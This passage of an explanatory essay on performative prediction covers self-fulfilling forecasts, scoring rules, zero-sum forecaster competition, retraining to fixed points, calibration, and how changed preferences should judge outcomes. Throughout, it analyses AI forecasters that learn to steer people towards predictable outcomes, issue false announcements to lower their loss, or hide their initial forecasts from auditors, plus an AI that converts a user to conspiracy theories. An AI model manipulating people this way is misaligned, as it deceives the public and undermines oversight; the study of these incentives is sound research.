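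The donor example is so extreme because the donor's reaction has a slope of exactly one. If a reaction is a straight line with slope s, lowering the whole line by one point lowers the correct forecast by 1/(1 − s) points. That is about 1.2 points at a slope of 0.14, two points at 0.5 and a hundred points at 0.99. Armstrong accepted that people rarely react as the donor does, and was more worried about forecasts that give people new ideas. An owner who hears that her profitable company will make nothing next year may conclude that it is doomed and close it, which makes the forecast correct.

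### Taking the reward for predictability out of the score

If the unpredictability term causes the trouble, developers could try to score only the squared error. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring a forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the distribution of outcomes it produces. In the city, the developers could draw two residents independently and set the loss to (p − y₁)(p − y₂), where each y is 1 for a resident who wants a car-free centre and 0 for one who does not. The expected value of this product is the squared error, (p − g(p))². All three correct announcements then have an expected loss of zero, and every other announcement has a higher one.

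This works only if the residents' answers are independent once the announcement is public. A jump in fuel prices, for example, would shift everyone's answers together. The expected loss would then include the uncertainty about the citywide share, and the AI would again gain from announcements that made this share easier to predict. The method also leaves the three correct announcements exactly tied.

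Boeken and colleagues' other remedy is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out for the person using the forecast, plus a small score for accuracy. This suits a hospital, which knows it wants patients to survive. The city has no comparable measure of success, because what its residents will count as a good outcome depends on the announcement.

### Making forecasters compete

The earlier answer to the intensive care problem was to ask for two forecasts of the risk of death, one with extra care (20 per cent) and one without it (90 per cent). But a forecaster scored on accuracy has a reason to lie about one of them. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital gives the extra care, and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster says the risk with extra care is above 90 per cent, the hospital withholds that care, and the expected squared error falls to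 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Nobody finds out that the forecast with extra care was false, because the hospital never tries it. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson's joint scoring rules avoid the result by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. The hospital judges each treatment by the most favourable forecast any forecaster gives for it.

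Suppose one forecaster gives the true risks and the other claims that the risk with extra care is 95 per cent. The hospital relies on the honest forecast and gives the care. The honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.16 and the liar's is 0.7225, so the liar is 0.5625 behind. If both lie, either can gain by switching to the truth. Neither gains from a patient whose fate is easier to predict, because that would improve both forecasters' accuracy without changing the difference between them.

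Hudson assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities and that each one's forecast is the best reply to the others'. Under these assumptions, the decision maker always takes the best action. Forecasts about actions not taken are less reliable, because a rival can exploit only large lies about them. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can work, and infers that developers are unlikely to get this kind of honesty by accident.

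In Hudson's experiments, small neural networks forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user, who then chose one. The training signal passed through the user's choice, so it directly rewarded influencing that choice. Networks trained this way with an ordinary score became very accurate about the action the user took but much less accurate across all eight, and the user's gains levelled off. With a zero-sum score, accuracy across all eight actions and the user's gains kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed influence that a network had already learned. When two slightly different versions of the same network competed, zero-sum training removed this influence faster and more completely than cutting it out of the training signal did.

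Competition does not carry over directly to the city. Suppose two AIs each submit a figure, the council publishes the average, and each AI's loss is its own squared error minus its rival's. If both submit 0.2, neither is ahead. But if one submits 1 instead, the published average is 0.6 and support rises to 0.7, which is 30 points from 1 and 50 points from 0.2, so the AI with the false figure wins. Similarly, submitting 0 beats a rival at 0.8, and submitting 0.6 beats a rival at 0.5. None of the correct announcements is stable, because each AI can move the outcome away from its rival's figure.

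Hudson's rule works because the forecast affects the patient only through the hospital's decision. The city could create a similar step by treating the announcement as the action. Two AIs would privately forecast for the council what share would follow each possible announcement, and the council would choose one to publish. As long as residents never saw the private forecasts, the AIs could affect the outcome only through the council's choice. But the council would have to decide which outcome it wanted, and it could fully trust only the forecast for the announcement it chose.

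### Whether ordinary training would lead to this

These calculations show which announcement would score best, but not whether training would produce an AI that finds it. *Predictors as Agents*, a blog post, argued that a powerful enough predictor would choose among correct forecasts by how easy each was to predict, and so would give the one that described the simplest future. In its example, Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and consults an AI. If the AI forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, which lead her to denounce him. If it forecasts that she will support him, they reconcile and she does.

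Its author later withdrew the argument. Suppose a model gives one of these forecasts 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and each comes true when given. The training data then contain the two outcomes in the same proportions, so training leaves those proportions unchanged. Training improves the model's description of each future but doesn't make it favour the more predictable one.

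The same reasoning applies in the city. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts a forecast towards each answer that comes in and treats the answer as given. When the AI announces 0.2, one resident in five pulls the forecast up by 0.8 and the other four pull it down by 0.2 each. These pulls cancel, so the forecast stays at 0.2, even though 0 would score better. Reinforcement learning could behave differently if the AI's published forecasts were themselves the actions it tried. It would try nearby announcements and repeat the ones that scored best. The forecast would then move down to 0 if it started at 0.2, and up to 1 if it started anywhere above 0.5.

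Even with that argument withdrawn, a model can still drift towards one forecast. Suppose forecast B always comes true, whereas forecast A fails one time in a hundred and B happens instead. A model that starts by giving B 30 per cent of the time, and then gives each forecast as often as it came true in the previous round, will give B 74 per cent of the time after a hundred rounds. B becomes more common because it fulfils itself more reliably, even though nothing in the training compares the two forecasts.

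Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explored the disagreement in a 2019 story about a prediction machine called Predict-O-Matic. One character expects the machine to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. Another replies that it only makes its outputs more like past observations, so it may cycle among forecasts without ever reaching a self-fulfilling one. A third compares it to a prediction market, where traders profit from events their rivals failed to foresee and so may gain by making the world more surprising. The two AIs in the city have the same incentive as these traders when they compete on a published average. Demski did not intend any of his characters to be right.

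*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a response to the story, describes how a predictor might reach a correct forecast without a detailed model of itself. It might have learned only that its forecasts tend to come true. If it drafts a forecast and finds that people's reactions would make it wrong, it may keep revising until the forecast matches what people would do. People who ask the same question repeatedly could also lead it to such a forecast. In the city, this process would end at a correct figure other than 0 or 1, so it explains how an AI might pick a future for the city but not why it would pick the most predictable one.

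*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports experiments suggesting that what a forecaster announces depends on how developers train and select it. In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best honest prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other in the next round. In another test, a model plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The model is meant to maximize only its current score, so if it cooperates, it is pursuing a benefit it should ignore.

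Models passed both tests under plain gradient training but often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but the selection favoured copies that had made their own later rounds easier. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in three of five runs even without this selection. Because it mostly repeated its last move, it associated cooperating with the good results of earlier cooperation.

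The researchers then simulated a news recommender whose choices changed its users' interests. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made those interests drift faster and further, though only after accuracy passed 60 per cent. Krueger and colleagues found that moving the models between copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one model's actions went to another, largely fixed the problem in the two simple tests but not in the recommender. The recommender was a single-layer network, and the researchers had built the drift in users' interests into the simulation, so the results show that selection can reward steering but not how much steering a large modern system would learn.

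Hudson lists selection as one of four ways an AI could come to steer the outcomes it predicts. A model might also search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent. Finally, a model trained only on historical data, which it could not have influenced, might behave differently once its forecasts had effects.

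A company could select forecasters without an unusual training method by running different ones in many cities and keeping those with the best record. If every city reacted like the one in the example, forecasters that announced 0 or 1 would have an average loss of 0.10, against 0.16 for those that correctly announced 0.2 or 0.8, so the company would keep the forecasters that made false announcements. At the slope of 0.14 from the poll experiment, the advantage would be much harder to detect. The company would need about 90,000 scored answers for each forecaster before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Few surveys are that large, but a platform with millions of users could easily collect that many answers.

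## Training procedures that arrive at a fixed point

Developers who want correct announcements can train a forecaster to look for a fixed point instead of the best score. Several methods do this, and some work no matter how people react. But in the city, whether they find 0.2 or 0.8 depends on technical details such as the AI's starting figure.

### Stable and optimal predictors

In 2020, Perdomo and three colleagues named performative prediction and distinguished two things a developer might want from a predictor. To state them for the city, let L(p, q) be the expected squared error from announcing p when a share q of residents ends up wanting a car-free centre. As in the previous section, the developers score the forecast against one resident drawn at random, so L(p, q) = p² − 2pq + q.

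- p is *performatively stable* if L(p, g(p)) ≤ L(p′, g(p)) for every rival p′.
- p is *performatively optimal* if L(p, g(p)) ≤ L(p′, g(p′)) for every rival p′.

A forecast p is performatively stable if no other forecast scores better when the outcome is held at g(p). The best forecast of a known share is that share, so p is performatively stable exactly when g(p) = p. Treutlein and Hudson prove this for every strictly proper scoring rule in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. The city's performatively stable announcements are therefore 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Its performatively optimal announcements are 0 and 1.

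A forecast can be performatively stable without being a stable fixed point. When half the residents want a car-free centre, no other forecast beats 0.5, so 0.5 is performatively stable. But it is not a stable fixed point, because after even the smallest error, repeated correction moves the forecast further from 0.5.

A developer can confirm that 0.2 is performatively stable by announcing it once and looking at the result. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimality is much harder to confirm, because the developer must also know what would have happened after every other possible announcement.

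### Retraining, and where it starts

The usual response to data that keep shifting is to refit the predictor to the latest data, release it, collect new data and repeat. In the city, after an announcement p, the best forecast for the new data is g(p), so each round of retraining replaces p with g(p). This is the repeated correction described earlier, and it leads to 0.2 from any start below 0.5 and to 0.8 from any start above 0.5.

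The 2020 paper gave a condition under which retraining converges, which Farina and Perdomo (2026) restate in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*:

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the predictor changes by one unit, β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. For a single-number forecast with squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition requires the reaction function's slope to stay between −1 and 1. The city example fails this condition because the steepest slope of its reaction function is 2.

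When the condition holds, there is only one fixed point, and retraining reaches it from every start. The theorem therefore covers only cases in which the forecaster has no choice to make. It would apply to the city if the developers allowed only announcements up to 0.4, since the slope there is 0.5 and the results stay within that range. But by setting that limit, the developers would be choosing the fixed point at 0.2.

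Chance can also determine which fixed point the training reaches. Suppose the AI starts with a forecast of 50 per cent and the developers measure the result with a poll of 1,000 residents. Half of the city wants a car-free centre, but the poll has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the poll shows 51.6 per cent, the AI announces that figure next, and without further polling errors the following results are 53.2, 56.4 and 62.8 per cent, on the way to 80. If the poll had erred in the other direction, support would have moved towards 20 per cent.

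Other search methods can find other fixed points. If the halving search described earlier starts from 0 and 1, it tries 0.5 first and stops there, at the one correct announcement that retraining almost never finds. If the search starts from 0 and 0.9, it ends at 0.2. Halving works only for a single number. Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for predictors with many parameters, finding a performatively stable one is computationally hard in general once εβ/γ is above one.

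Developers can force retraining to converge even when people react strongly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty of δp² to the squared error, so that the model announces g(p)/(1 + δ) each round instead of g(p). His analysis covers straight-line reactions, but the penalty also makes retraining converge in the city if δ is above one, because the steepest slope is then below one. With δ = 1.5, retraining converges to 0.05 from every starting forecast.

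Support is then 12.5 per cent, so the announcement of 0.05 is false. Hardt's formula recovers the correct announcement by multiplying by (1 + δ − β)/(1 − β), where β now stands for the slope of the reaction. The slope near 0.05 is 0.5, so the factor is four and the answer is 0.2. But a penalty on (1 − p)² would have led just as reliably to 0.8. The outcome for the city now depends on the developers' choice of penalty rather than on the starting point, and they may have made that choice for purely technical reasons.

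Hardt is mainly interested in rankings. If clicks on a platform depend 90 per cent on where it displays an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality, suitably controlled retraining eventually ranks items by quality. The result assumes that some part of what people want does not depend on the predictions. It recovers the items' order but not their numerical values, so it is little help to a city that needs to forecast a single share.

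### Adjusting the forecast as if the outcome were fixed

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss downhill. When the forecast affects the outcome, the slope of the loss L(p, g(p)) has two parts:

2(p − g(p)) + (1 − 2p)g′(p)

The left-hand part comes from the forecast's error, and the right-hand part comes from its influence on residents. A *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat g(p) as a constant when calculating the slope, removes the right-hand part. Ordinary training on recorded answers has the same effect (see the previous section).

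At 0.2, the left-hand part is zero and the right-hand part is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A learner that used both parts would lower its forecast until it reached 0, the report that maximises its score. A learner with a stop-gradient raises its forecast when support exceeds it, lowers it when support falls short, and can settle only where the two are equal.

Each adjustment depends only on the error at the current point. It doesn't compare 0.2 with 0.8, so the learner moves to whichever lies in the direction of its first correction. Its basins of attraction in the city are the same as those of retraining.

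Small steps also make forecasts that overshoot converge, as averaging did in the second wheat market. In that market, a forecaster who moves a tenth of the way towards each result reduces the error by a quarter each time.

Treutlein and Hudson think a system might acquire a stop-gradient in its own reasoning. If it trains only on historical data, which it cannot influence, it may learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs without learning to steer events. They prefer such an oracle to one that maximises its score, because it reports what it believes and does not pick a fixed point to serve its own goal. They argue that it is safest if the only fixed point is safe, or if a fixed point reached at random is likely to be safe.

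This protection is easy to lose because reinforcement learning and selection by score bring back the incentive to steer preferences, as Treutlein and Hudson also note. A system can also revise its forecast privately until it reaches 0.8 and then publish 0.8 as its first announcement, leaving no public record of its initial forecast.

### Forecasts that are right on average

Stop-gradients and retraining cannot find a correct announcement where none exists. Against someone like Holmes, retraining produces the announcements 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, as Farina and Perdomo point out in an almost identical example. Real outcomes can also jump when a prediction crosses a threshold. Public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, and students just below it are much more likely to graduate than those just above.

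Perdomo showed in 2025 that a forecaster can cope with any such reaction by choosing announcements at random. His proof has five steps.

1. Imagine a harder problem. In each round, the forecaster announces a figure p, and an adversary who has seen it picks the outcome y.
2. Choose a list of tests. Each test c gives every announcement a weight c(p) between −1 and 1, and the forecaster must keep the running total of c(p)(y − p) close to zero. Known algorithms keep these totals to around √n after n rounds, whatever the adversary does.
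3. Replace the adversary with real people. They may react in any way at all, but they cannot be harder to predict than an adversary.
4. Keep all n announcements. From then on, draw one of them at random each time a forecast is needed.
5. Divide the totals by n to get the average error on each test. This shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the extra error from having seen only a sample of people's reactions.

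The K29 algorithm can keep its errors balanced even when an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. For each forecast it considers, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those made on similar forecasts. It then announces a forecast for which this total is zero. If the total is positive for every possible forecast, meaning that outcomes have tended to be too high, it announces 1, which no outcome can exceed. In either case, the next error does not add to the imbalance.

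K29 uses the intermediate value theorem, as the 1954 argument for a single share did, but applies it to the forecaster's record of errors. The forecaster can make that record continuous by using tests that vary smoothly with the announcement, so people's reactions don't have to be continuous.

When the reaction to a forecast jumps at some threshold, a forecaster can randomise between announcements on either side of the jump and be right on average, as with Moriarty's coin toss. Suppose the intensive care unit's forecaster announces a risk of exactly 70 per cent for five patients in seven, chosen at random, and slightly above 70 per cent for the other two. The five get no extra care and have a 90 per cent risk of death, while the two get extra care and have a 20 per cent risk. On average, 70 per cent die, as forecast.

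This guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee that each announced forecast is correct. Each of the hospital's forecasts is wrong by 20 or 50 points, and a test that separated patients at exactly 70 from those just above 70 would expose the errors. The forecasts pass the smooth tests only because those tests give nearly equal weight to nearly equal figures.

If K29 used only one test, which weighted every announcement equally, its announcements in the city would alternate between 100 and 0 per cent support, assuming the developers count every resident. Actual support would alternate between 90 and 10 per cent. The average announcement and the average result would both be 50 per cent, even though every announcement was ten points off. A longer list of tests rules this out but needs more data. For ten tests and 95 per cent confidence, Perdomo's bound on the average error is about 12 percentage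 points after 10,000 rounds and about one point after a million. The actual error may be smaller, but a city that makes one forecast every five years would take 50,000 years to complete 10,000 rounds. The method suits hospitals and platforms, where each prediction about a person counts as a round.

Farina and Perdomo have since extended the idea from calibration to any learning method with *no regret*, meaning that its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed predictor on the same data. If developers draw at random from the predictors such a method has produced, the mixture is performatively stable however people react to the predictions. Here too, every announcement in a stable mixture can be wrong. An even mixture of 0 and 1 is stable in the city, because its average loss is 0.10, while the best single forecast for the resulting data, 0.5, would have a loss of 0.25.

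A large social media platform may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year, so the number of releases a method needs is a practical obstacle. A later paper by Farina and Perdomo (2026), *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, gives a method whose number of releases grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. The method finds mixtures of predictors. They also show that, if εβ/γ is at most one, developers can replace a mixture with the average of its predictors, which will be performatively stable. The city again does not meet this condition. A forecaster that announces 0.2 a quarter of the time and 0.8 otherwise is right every time, but announcing the average, 0.65, would produce support of 72.5 per cent.

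### Correct, and worst of all

Perdomo's other result is a warning about calibration itself. He constructs a reaction for which a forecaster can pass every smooth test as closely as one likes and still have almost the highest loss possible:

- g(p) = p + 0.01, for p up to 0.5
- g(p) = p − 0.01, for p above 0.5

No single announcement is correct, because the event's actual probability always differs from the announced one by one percentage point. A forecaster who announces 0.5 half the time and a slightly higher probability the other half is right on average, since the two errors cancel. But the event then has about a 50% chance of happening, so the expected squared error is about 0.25. Announcing 0 would make the event almost certain not to happen and reduce the expected squared error to 0.01.

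Retraining leads to the bad solution here. The forecast starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.01 each round until it reaches 0.50, then alternates between 0.50 and 0.51.

The same thing happens in the city without randomisation. An announcement of 0.5 is correct, yet its expected loss of 0.25 is higher than that of any other announcement, correct or not. Retraining happens to avoid 0.5, but a forecaster that found 0.5 by bisecting the interval from 0 to 1 would pass every calibration test.

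Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer outcomes as well as describe them. That is persuasive for the hospital, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. For preferences, a low loss only means that residents largely agree. An evenly divided city is the hardest to forecast, but its residents are not necessarily worse off than those of a city where four in five want the same thing. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2023) separate the two aims. Their method learns how outcomes respond to predictions, and a decision maker can then compare goals, including accuracy and particular outcomes.

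### Telling which basin a system is in

Suppose an auditor finds that the city's AI has announced 0.8 several times and has been right every time. The auditor can conclude from this record that 0.8 is a fixed point, but not that 0.2 and 0.5 were also available. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the general problem that data generated by a single model cover only the predictions that model made.

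The starting point is the most useful clue. Retraining from the baseline of 0.30 leads to 0.2, so if the AI began with data from before any forecast and now announces 0.8, retraining alone cannot explain it. The city may have changed, or a penalty, a selection process or a person may have pushed the forecast past 0.5. Persistent errors are another clue. A system that keeps announcing 0 while 10 per cent of residents want a car-free centre has not reached a fixed point and is probably maximising its score.

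While the forecast is still moving, three successive figures can reveal more. Hardt shows that, for a straight-line reaction, the ratio of one change to the previous change gives the slope, and that the slope and the figures together give the fixed point. Applied to the city without a penalty, his method gives:

| Successive announcements | Ratio of changes | Implied fixed point | Where retraining ends |
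|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 0.42, 0.34, 0.27 | 0.875 | −0.22 | 0.2 |

A ratio above one means that the forecast is moving away from the implied fixed point, so the auditor should look at the direction of movement instead. An impossible value such as −0.22 shows that the reaction is not linear over that range, which is a reason to suspect other fixed points. These readings assume that the city reacts the same way throughout. Hardt notes that if the reaction changes between rounds, the ratio no longer measures only the reaction's strength.

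Once the forecast has settled, the auditor has no changes to compare and would have to disturb it. Announcing 0.84 would produce 0.82, then 0.81, which confirms that 0.8 is stable. Only an announcement below 0.5 would reveal the other basin, and continued retraining from there would take the city to 0.2.

It is safer to rerun the training in a simulation from several starting points. If all the runs end at the same figure, the starting point did not matter. If they split into groups, each group corresponds to a basin. But the simulation needs a reaction function, and the AI's records cover only a small part of it. Kim and Perdomo's method learns from randomly assigned predictions, which here would require the experiment on whole cities described earlier. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built a dataset of reactions by releasing different models in the real world, and most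 experiments in the field add an invented reaction to existing data.

Testing the forecast on a panel of residents would be cheaper but could give the wrong answer. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which people in the sample fulfil the prediction while the wider population acts in ways that make it false. The paper derives limits on the resulting error from the share of people in the sample who change their behaviour in response to the prediction. These limits loosen as more people respond, so a panel is less informative about forecasts that have more influence on people.

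## Which preferences should judge the outcome

An auditor who knew that 0.2 and 0.8 were both available would still not know which would be better for the city. The usual test is how many people get what they want. Suppose that in five years the council does whatever most residents then prefer.

| Announcement | Council's decision | Residents who get what they want |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cars stay | 80% |
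| 0.8 | Cars go | 80% |

The test ends in a tie, and better surveys would not break it, because the forecast changes both the outcome and the preferences used to judge it. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) asked how anyone can evaluate an economic system "with a measuring rod that itself changes with the system".

An AI that maximised the number of satisfied residents would announce the same false figures as one that maximised its accuracy score. Announcing 0 leads to 10 per cent support and announcing 1 leads to 90 per cent, so 90 per cent of residents get what they want either way.

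The tie might disappear if someone asked residents to rank full situations, including how busy the streets are. The resident who wants a car-free centre only if the streets are busy gives the same ranking after either forecast. Suppose the 60 per cent of residents who would support a ban after an announcement of 0.8, but not after 0.2, were all like her. Another 20 per cent want the cars gone in either case, so 80 per cent would always rank a busy car-free centre above one with cars. The better announcement would then be 0.8, by a standard that doesn't depend on the forecast. The driver who stops enjoying his trips into town is the hard case, because the forecast changes how he ranks even the full situations. Suppose from now on that the whole 60 per cent are like him.

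### Before the forecast or after it

Suppose also that 30 per cent of residents want a car-free centre today, the same as the baseline. By their present preferences, keeping the cars satisfies 70 per cent and a ban satisfies 30, so the forecast of 0.2 is better. This standard is attractive because the AI's announcement cannot change what people wanted before they heard it, so the AI gains nothing by making them easier to please.

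But people sometimes have good reason to change their preferences. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a first child, change both what a person knows and what she cares about. Someone who has not had the experience cannot know how she would value it afterwards. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, draw on Paul to argue that an AI that anchors people to their current values may keep them from such experiences. A resident who has never lived near a car-free street may likewise be unable to know how she would value living near one.

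The preferences people end up with should also count, because the residents in five years will have to live with the result and will know what it is like. The best-known objection comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who discussed the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour (*Sour Grapes*, 1983). If people stop wanting what they cannot have, their contentment is poor evidence that things have gone well for them.

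An announcement of 0.2 could have this effect in the city. Support falls from 30 per cent to 20, and some of those who drop out may be giving up on something they think they will never get. But an announcement of 0.8 could lead people to talk themselves into liking what they expect to happen. Elster's objection therefore casts doubt on later satisfaction after either forecast and does not favour one over the other.

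### Improvement without a fixed standard

Von Weizsäcker thought that economists could still speak of progress when tastes adapt. In his model, a person's tastes depend on their past consumption, with older consumption mattering less. Tastes are *adaptive* if people value what they are used to more than they would if they were used to something else. He accepted that two situations can't be compared directly if people used to each one prefer it to the other. Instead, he asked whether people could move from one to the other through steps they would approve of at the time.

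Suppose residents who are used to cars would reject a car-free centre but would like one pedestrian street. Once they are used to the street, they want to extend it to the whole centre. Residents prefer each step given their tastes when they take it, so the car-free centre counts as better than the original one, even though they would have refused to change the whole centre at once.

This reasoning would be worthless if approved steps could also lead back to the start. Von Weizsäcker's main theorem is that, if tastes are adaptive and certain technical conditions hold, no path of improvements is circular, and there is a function V such that V(z) > V(x) exactly when a path of improvements leads from x to z. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he concluded that welfare economics remains possible with changing preferences if and only if they are adaptive.

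Public forecasts undermine this solution because they can change tastes before anyone has experienced the outcome. Suppose the AI announces 0.8, four in five residents come to want the cars gone, and the council bans them. The AI then announces 0.2, four in five come to want the cars back, and the council allows them again. Most residents approved of each step at the time, yet the city is back where it began. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that tastes change in response to what people consume, whereas here they change in response to the forecasts people read.

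Vanberg raises other objections to von Weizsäcker's theory in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*. The theory assumes that people prefer a path of improvements to staying where they are, which is plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for tobacco. It might also justify coercion. If the end of the path is better, a policy maker could force people to go there immediately, as a parent might force a child to play the piano. Vanberg points to an alternative, *choice individualism*, which requires only that people be free to choose and so doesn't need to rank the results.

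That is a good reason to let the city vote on the ban instead of having an expert decide. It does not help the AI choose its announcement, because the announcement will determine the result of the vote.

### Weighing earlier and later selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that a person whose values will change should choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. This compromise gives some authority to her future self, who will live with the decision, without letting that self overrule her present self, who makes it.

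In the city, give weight w to preferences after the forecast and 1 − w to preferences before it. The two announcements then score:

- 0.2, cars stay: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.8w
- 0.8, cars go: 0.3(1 − w) + 0.8w

The lower announcement wins unless w is exactly one, because the later preferences tie and the earlier ones favour it. But this result is fragile. If the upper fixed point were 0.85 instead of 0.8, so that a ban satisfied 85 per cent of residents, the higher announcement would win for any w above about 0.89. It would also win at lower weights if residents came to like the car-free centre more strongly than they had liked the cars. There is no agreed way to compare the strength of a person's feelings before and after such a change.

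The weights are the main difficulty. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note that if people reassess their weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans. They also doubt that weights and values can be separated, since a person's present values may include a view about how much her future self should count. A forecast could change that view too. For example, residents who have heard the forecast of 0.8 may care less about what they used to want.

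### Reflection, and standards that do not rest on preference

Perhaps the AI should ignore both sets of actual preferences and ask what residents would want if they were well informed and had thought carefully. This standard would discount a wish for a car-free centre that rested on a false belief about air pollution, or a dislike of buses that came from never having taken one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, a 2004 proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at, is an ambitious version of this idea.

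Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach the ideal state of mind. Roderick Firth's earlier version of the idea, published in 1952, required an observer who knew and perceived everything. In the city, moreover, each forecast is true once published, so residents at 0.2 and residents at 0.8 could all be perfectly informed, including about one another. If the driver would endorse cars on reflection in one case and their removal in the other, reflection also produces two answers.

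A standard that does not rest on preferences avoids this problem. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference that an AI has induced is not the same as flourishing. It builds on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges a society by what people are actually able to do and be. The council could ask how many residents can reach a doctor within half an hour, how many children can walk to school safely and how clean the air is. Residents' opinion of a ban would not change the answers, though the ban itself might.

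Someone still has to decide which capabilities matter and how to trade them off. Banning cars may help children walk to school but make it harder for some disabled residents to see a doctor. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* acknowledges that economists' reluctance to judge what makes a good life protects pluralism. The capability standard is most useful where residents with quite different tastes would agree on a list of capabilities, but such a list may leave out the part of the city's choice that residents dispute.

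### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues turned the question into mathematics. They started from the *Markov decision process*, the usual model of an AI that acts in a series of steps. In that model, an action a taken in a state s leads to a new state s′ with some probability, and a fixed reward function gives the step a score. They added a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change θ as well as the world:

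T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so one person may score the same step differently before and after their θ changes. A notion of alignment is a rule for deciding which θ scores each step. The AI *influences* a person if their θ develops differently than it would have had the AI done nothing.

Their central example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. One viewing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal if the AI stops. He would score each step as follows.

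| | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose we score each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he objects only to the first viewing. An AI that maximises this total will convert him. If we score every step by his final preferences, converting him scores higher even over a single step, 100 to 10. If we score every step by his initial preferences, the AI leaves him alone. But under this rule, if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him back if he recovers by chance.

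Two other examples show what else can go wrong. Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Diana, tired and scrolling on her sofa, does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more.

| Notion of alignment | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek | Diana |
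|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at that step | Converts | Leaves alone | Nudges |
| Final | Those held at the end | Converts | Encourages until the last step | Nudges |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Leaves alone | Encourages | Leaves alone |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Leaves alone | Encourages | Leaves alone |
| Constrained real-time | Those held at that step, with no influence allowed | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
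| Myopic | Those held at that step, with no planning ahead | Leaves alone | Encourages | Leaves alone |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |

*ParetoUD* is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The AI may act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one for which no other passing policy would be rated higher in one state of mind without being rated lower in another. The rule generalises a test Pettigrew suggested in 2022, under which a nudge passes if people think it beneficial both before and after it. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had asked only whether people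 think so afterwards, a test that successfully converting Bob would pass.

The initial standard fails Derek. He originally wants to be a poet, but becoming one makes him miserable. Even an AI that serves only his original preferences therefore has a reason to change him, and it pushes him into a life he hates and keeps him there.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be very useful. Under the two notions that never change anyone in the table, Diana stays on her sofa. Most people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but their numbers are the same, so no rule that uses only the mathematics of the model can treat them differently.

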